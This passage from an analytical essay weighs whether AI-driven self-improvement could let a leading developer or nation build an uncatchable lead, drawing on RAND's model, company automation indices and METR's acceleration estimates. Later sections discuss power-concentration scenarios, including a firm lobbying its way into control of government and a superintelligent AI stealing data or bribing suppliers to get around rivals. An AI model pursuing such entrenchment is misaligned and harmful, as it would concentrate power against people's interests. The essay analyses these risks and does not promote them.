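Here *m* is how many times faster software improves once AI does the research, and 1.4 is the current rate of software improvement in log units per year. The variable *s* is the share of software progress that matters for the leader's technology, and θ (theta) is the share of the resulting advantage that the leader keeps. If *m* is 4, *s* is 1/2 and θ is 1/4, then λ*x* is 0.53. RAND cites evidence for *s* but none for θ.

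RAND defines θ as the share that remains after copying, so if a quarter is the right figure, copying doesn't need to be subtracted again. But this assumes that the retained quarter never leaks, and followers usually keep learning a technology for years after its invention. RAND estimates that for ordinary technology, a gap closes by about 15 percent a year, and by 30 percent at most. The table subtracts these rates and applies to a leader whose technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's, the only gap for which RAND's formula gives the right speed.

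| Share of the advantage retained (θ) | λ*x* by RAND's formula | After subtracting 0.15 (derived) | After subtracting 0.30 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| 5% | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

With ordinary copying at 15 percent a year, the gap would reinforce itself only if the leader kept at least 7 percent of its advantage. At 30 percent a year, the leader would have to keep at least 14 percent. So even a fourfold speed-up in research does not guarantee a growing lead.

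Recent test scores suggest that leaders have kept little of their progress to themselves. In the two years to August 2026, the best American score on the ECI rose by 32.5 points, but the lead over China grew by only half a point. That is about 1.5 percent of the American gain, although the margins of error would allow 10 percent or more. This figure is a rough guide to θ, because Chinese developers also made their own discoveries. American companies also sold access to most of their best models in those years, and a leader that kept its best model for its own researchers might retain more.

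### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow progress inside AI companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal July records and grouped them into categories. Its model Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

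By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means AI did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of it.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If the tasks that Claude led had taken 26 percent of researchers' time, and Claude now finished them instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks could raise this figure, while time spent checking its work would lower it. The index also relies on Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

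OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 working days of AI ag
time for every day they worked themselves. But in successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in more than half the time, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these measures of activity.

Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to automate, though AI is improving at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude picked the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

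*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

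In November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both statements could be true. If new ideas are becoming harder to find, AI may be doing a great deal just to keep progress at its old pace. The feedback would then exist but not yet be strong enough to speed up progress.

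### Whether progress has sped up

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

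The main evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives a figure of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company adapts its models to benchmarks less than others do.

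If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling, *m* in RAND's formula is 1.8. If a quarter of the advantage is retained, λ*x* is 0.14, about the same as the 15 percent a year by which copying usually closes a gap. METR's range from 1.3 to 3 gives values of λ*x* from 0.04 to 0.28, so the measured feedback may or may not be strong enough to widen a lead. This calculation treats METR's figure for overall progress as if it applied to software alone, and assumes that rivals get no help from AI in their own research.

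Other evidence from Anthropic is harder to interpret. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

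Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it seems to believe that it has methods its rivals lack.

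A single strong model can make progress appear to have sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in Anthropic's scores when it released Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it changed with the next model, Opus 4.6. The post also suggests that the jump could be temporary, because Mythos Preview may just have been a larger model.

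Epoch AI's brief of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. A straight line through Epoch's record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 reaches about 168 by the day of the model's release, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months ahead of the trend. The earlier records were all within about 2 points of that line. This is some evidence of acceleration, but one score does not establish a new trend, and more computing power could also have produced it. Several models in a row on a steeper line would be more convincing, especially if computing power had not grown faster as well. Nor does a high score mean that a model can replace researchers. When Epoch gave Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra real tasks from its own work, neither met the standard it expects of employees.

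### One developer or all of them

RAND's calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research, but followers can also use their rivals' public models for research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that such models are quickly getting better at the skills useful for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The leader's advantage comes from the difference between the AI its own researchers use and the best AI available to everyone else. If this difference is small, AI speeds up research at all developers, and the leader gains little.

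If the feedback mainly favoured the leader, the companies with the best internal models should speed up first and by the most, and the others should fall more months behind. The scores up to August 2026 do not clearly show this pattern. Anthropic's best score rose by 18.0 points in the year to August, compared with 14.4 the year before. OpenAI's yearly gain fell from 20.9 points to 11.7, although its researchers also used AI heavily. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek also gained less than the year before. The switch to reasoning models in the earlier year probably made that year's gains unusually large for most developers.

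Both leading companies then made large gains in the autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out within about a week of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and roughly tied with it on the ECI. Whatever feedback Anthropic had did not give it a lasting lead over OpenAI.

Chinese developers' progress will provide a further test. Their best model in the August data, Kimi K3, scored 157.3 in July. If they keep gaining 16 points a year, as they did over the previous two years, they will reach 174 around August 2027, almost nine months after Fable 5.2. If they get there within five or six months of Fable 5.2, AI's help with research, or copying, will have sped them up as well. If they take a year, and even longer to match the next American models, the leaders will be pulling away.

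Even that would not prove that self-improvement was the cause, because Chinese developers also have far fewer chips. Google DeepMind is a better comparison because a shortage of chips is less likely to explain its results. It would be good evidence that the feedback favours whoever is ahead if Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI was speeding up their research, and Google's lag behind them, measured in months, grew steadily despite similar growth in computing power. For now, Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score is evidence against this.

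## Checking how else AI differs from national economies

Even if self-improvement proves weak, the history of countries could be a poor guide to AI. Britain's rivals had decades to learn its methods, and Britain could not stop them. An AI developer's rivals may have only months, and the developer can decide who uses its best model.

### Whether copying can keep pace with invention

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that people would go on leaking and spying at a human pace even if AI made research a hundred times faster. He returned to the point in a 2025 discussion with Davidson. If AI sped up China's progress a hundredfold, foreign engineers would still have to buy a new Chinese product, take it apart, work out how to make it and set up production. By the time they finished, the product would be long out of date. Leaks would also mostly stop once AI systems did the research, because hardly any people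 would know the secrets.

Davidson saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying. Someone who copies a product starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration, and can use AI for the rest of the work. Kokotajlo then realised they were imagining different situations. Davidson assumed both sides had similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo assumed one side had capable AI months before the other.

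The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the leader progresses at a hundred times the ordinary pace and that engineers without AI need a year to copy a product.

| Speed-up in copying | Time to copy | The leader's progress in that time, in years at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 100 |
| 10-fold | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 50-fold | 1 week | 2 |
| 100-fold | 4 days | 1 |

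Kokotajlo expected a follower whose AI was six months behind to copy faster than people could alone, but more slowly than the leader invented. He based a rough estimate on *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. When the leader's research in the scenario runs at a hundred times the ordinary speed, the AI of a project six months behind is still not as good at research as the best people. Later, by his reading, the leader's research remains about a hundred times as fast as that of a project six months behind. That would put the follower near the top of the table. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead in such a scenario could be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and he accepted that copying might then be too slow. But a scenario that assumes such rapid progress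 is not evidence that it will happen. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was that progress had roughly doubled in speed. At that pace, a follower that takes a year to copy a product is behind by two years of progress at the ordinary speed, even if copying does not speed up at all.

When everyone's research speeds up, a lead measured in months tends to shrink. Slow leaks also work against this effect. In the discussion below *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know which effect was stronger.

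Davidson's other argument is that the leader's own companies would spread the technology by selling it. AI supplies mental work, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and no single country has most of these. In the Forethought essay, he notes that an American ban on selling AI services abroad would cost American companies much revenue and could drive their customers to Chinese rivals. Kokotajlo agreed that companies would sell abroad but doubted that this would protect the buyers. He pointed out that European colonisers had also built factories and railways on other people's land. Davidson answered that a government can tax whatever companies produce on its territory.

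This argument is stronger for income than for capability. A German factory could run on an American model for years without anyone in Germany learning how to train one. Foreign sales therefore make one country less likely to end up with nearly all the world's output, but they do not ensure that followers will build equally good AI.

By the end, much of the disagreement was about how fast factories can multiply. Davidson argued that once rapid progress in software ran out, followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If the world still needed years to build robots and factories, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo accepted this reasoning but expected that building to overlap with the rapid progress in software. He thought the leader might own more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time a follower had closed a six-month gap in AI.

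A country that starts with a quarter of the world's physical capital must triple it to own half, assuming that nobody else builds anything. To do this in six months, it must double its capital every 3.8 months. At Davidson's original estimate of one doubling a year, which he later thought might be too slow, the country's share would rise only from 25 to 32 percent in that time. A six-month lead could therefore be decisive only if factories and robots multiplied more than three times as fast as he first estimated.

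### Companies instead of countries

Companies can stay far apart in productivity even when they share a country, a language and a legal system. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), an OECD paper by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, used company accounts from about two dozen countries to study these gaps. It defined the frontier as the most productive 5 percent of companies in each industry each year.

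From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8 percent a year in companies at the frontier and 0.6 percent in other companies. In services, it grew by 3.6 and 0.4 percent. At these rates, the ratio of output per worker at the frontier to that in other companies rose by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 45 percent in services. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal suggest that new methods were spreading more slowly from the best companies to the rest. The gap widened more in service industries where governments had done less to encourage competition.

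The frontier in this study is a different group of companies each year, so a widening gap between it and other companies does not show that particular companies kept their leads. Productivity is also hard to separate from prices, because a company that charges more for the same product appears to produce more. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal tried to correct for this and still found a widening gap, but they also found signs that frontier companies in services had gained market power.

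Later research raised further doubts. Matej Bajgar and colleagues at the OECD found in 2020 that Orbis, the database behind the study, contains too few small and young companies, which makes it less reliable for measuring how far other companies lag behind the most productive ones. In *Fading Stars* (2019), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that the top American companies' contribution to national productivity growth had fallen by more than a third since 2000. The biggest companies are not always the most productive, so this does not directly contradict the OECD study, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few giants were pulling ever further ahead in productivity.

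Even taken at face value, the OECD figures show a slow divergence. Frontier companies outgrew others by two or three percentage points a year, while a 100-fold gap in RAND's model requires a difference of about 26 points. The OECD study is good evidence that companies in the same market do not catch up automatically, but not that a leader can become impossible to catch.

A more important difference is that a company that falls behind can disappear, because it runs out of money or a rival buys it. A country that falls behind still has its people and land, and can try again a generation later. A lead over one company is therefore easier to make permanent than a lead over a country, because another developer there can take the failed company's place, as has happened repeatedly in China.

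The reverse holds for the leader, which has to stay ahead of everyone. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though Christiano did not think this plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could use advanced technology to lobby its way into control of it. Davidson adds that a company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it can more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals.

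### Keeping the best model private

England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but, as Kokotajlo recounts in his 2019 article, spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officials. An AI developer has a better chance of keeping its technology from spreading, because customers can use a model over the internet without having a copy, and the developer can reserve its best model for its own researchers.

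A December 2026 forecast, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. It uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, to estimate what would happen if a developer had to wait before using each new model in its own research. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The final delay is longer than the wait because each model is late to help build the next. Researchers can still use the previous model in the meantime, which limits the delay because that model is only slightly worse.

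A rival that relied on the leader's public models, and got each one 60 days after the leader's own staff did, would be in a similar position. If it were otherwise equal to the leader, it would reach superintelligence about four months later. That delay could be dangerous, but it is no longer than the lags Chinese developers have already had. A rival with good models of its own would lose less time.

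Withholding a model also costs money. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a leading project could live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years. His example was DeepMind, which was losing something like a billion dollars a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure ran at almost $40 billion a year. A company that stopped selling would need investors or a government to cover a cost about forty times DeepMind's losses.

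A leading developer could instead sell only its second-best model, as Kokotajlo suggested in the later discussion. This is much cheaper, provided that no competitor sells anything better. That condition was not met in November 2026. If Anthropic had withheld Claude Fable 5.2, customers could have bought GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about as capable. A developer that is far ahead can withhold its best model and keep its customers, but in a close race it would lose them. Secrecy is therefore more useful for prolonging a long lead than for turning a short lead into a long one. A government could change this by restricting sales by all its developers at once.

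Other companies can also withhold things the leader needs. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines advanced chip factories need. If the leader offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower once it had equally good AI. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by stealing its data, buying the company or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson thought dealing with the suppliers would still take many months, because ASML had built up its equipment from years of their output. If he is right, the leader would have to share its gains with ASML or use up much of its lead replacing the company.

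### Better models and higher incomes

Measurements of the frontier compare models, while most research on countries compares incomes. A better model raises income only if people use it. Suppose the leader's AI raises output by 20 percent wherever firms use it, but they use it in only a tenth of the economy. National output then rises by 2 percent. If the follower's AI raises output by 15 percent where it is used, but firms use it in half of the economy, its national output rises by 7.5 percent.

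RAND notes in an article about its report that China has shown it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale, so it might gain an economic advantage without having the best models. A seven-month lag between models is therefore weak evidence about which economy will gain more.

In January 2026, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers considered whether AI would cause a second "Great Divergence" like the one that began with the Industrial Revolution. Its paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, describes the past 25 years as a time of convergence, which is too generous because catch-up stalled around 2015. CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* reports that the Council concludes AI is likely to widen the gaps between countries, with the United States gaining most on present trends.

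Much of the Council's evidence concerns investment. Between 2013 and 2024, private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union. This gap helps explain why the leading developers are American. It is weaker evidence of who will benefit, because a European firm can use an American model without having paid to develop it.

The Council's collected estimates of AI's effect on output are also modest compared with what the claim about unrecoverable leads implies. Most cover about ten years, and they range from about 1 percent to 45 percent. If AI raised American income by 7 percent, Goldman Sachs's estimate, and did nothing for China, it would undo about two and a half years of China's catch-up at its pace since 2021. A 45 percent gain would undo between 13 and 14 years. Either gain would be a serious setback for China but would leave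 the American level within reach.

The Council argues that recent investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates, because AI-related spending added 1.3 percent to output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. But that figure measures spending on building AI, while the estimates concern what people will later produce with it. A country can spend heavily on a technology that turns out to raise productivity very little.

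Productivity gains can also take a long time to appear. The Council notes that much of the gain of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. If the leader's firms needed ten years to reorganise around AI and the follower's needed eight, the follower would benefit 17 months earlier, even if its models arrived seven months later. Poorer followers are more likely to take longer than the leader, because they often lack the skills and infrastructure to use a new technology well.

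These comparisons may fail for AI that can do all human work. The Council leaves such AI out of its analysis, although the strong claim is mainly about it. Firms were slow to benefit from computers partly because people had to learn new skills and redesign their work, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of this itself. The Council cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that output could grow by 45 percent a year with such AI. At that rate, a seven-month head start would make the leader about 24 percent richer than an otherwise equal follower. The gap would become overwhelming only if growth were much faster or the leader found a way to hold the follower back.

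### Using a temporary lead to block rivals

Most of the evidence on catch-up since 1950 comes from a period when the leading country let its allies catch up and often helped them. The United States gave aid to western Europe and Japan and opened its markets to their goods. Growth regressions measure what followers achieved under those conditions, so they cannot show what would happen if a leader used its advantage to stop them.

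European settlers used superior weapons and transport to take most of the land in North America and Australia, and their descendants kept it long after other countries had acquired the same technology. Economists' statistics include the United States and Australia as rich countries but don't count the peoples who lost the land as followers. Country-level data therefore leave out some of the clearest cases in which a temporary lead had permanent results.

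An AI company could entrench itself more peacefully. In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines a company that automates its research first and uses the resulting burst of progress to buy most of the world's AI chips. It could outbid its rivals because better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip, or because its demonstrations attracted more investment. It might also lobby for rules that favoured it, or attack its competitors' computers. Davidson thinks such a monopoly might last months or years, but the company would have to fend off antitrust cases throughout. Its government would also have strong reasons to intervene, since the company could turn its growing industrial power to military use.

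Countries could also compete for resources that nobody yet owns, and the largest are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all others combined. If every country takes new resources in proportion to its output, a leader with 60 percent of world output keeps a 60 percent share. If the leader instead takes 90 percent of the new resources, its share of everything rises to about 90 percent, because the new resources are so much larger than the old. Davidson leaves open which is more likely. Other countries might resist if they saw they were about to become powerless, but the leader might be able to convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

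A seven-month lead would be decisive in this way only if the leader claimed most of these resources, and could defend them, before the follower could launch its own missions. Today's spacecraft take more than seven months just to reach Jupiter. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also forbids countries to claim territory in space, though a country strong enough to take the solar system might ignore it. Space resources therefore make a better case that a very large lead could become permanent than that a short one would.

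Deliberate action makes an unrecoverable lead more plausible than the record of economic growth alone suggests. It also means that a follower's chances depend less on how fast technology spreads than on whether the leader tries to stop the follower from catching up and whether other governments allow that.

### Slowing down by choice

A leader can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces part of the announcement. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its trained parameters from theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks a long delay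 because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect. Lifland reports that in its model the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and researchers can use any better methods they find when training begins. Both views could be right, because a company can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if its research has barely slowed.

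Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of Anthropic's research by about two weeks, and the arrival of AI able to do nearly all office work by about four. A much larger slowdown would need tighter limits on research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15 percent of their computing power on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by a year. All these figures come from the same forecasting group or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

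A delay of a few days or weeks would leave most of an American lead of six to twelve months intact, but a year's delay would use up all of it unless China slowed down too. Anthropic's pause might even protect its lead if better security prevented a rival from stealing a model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for going slower, but it also supports export controls and warns that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It adds that Anthropic has at times given up large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A leader may therefore slow both itself and its rivals. If a follower then catches up, we would need to know how much each had slowed before treating this as evidence that the follower could have caught up by its own efforts.
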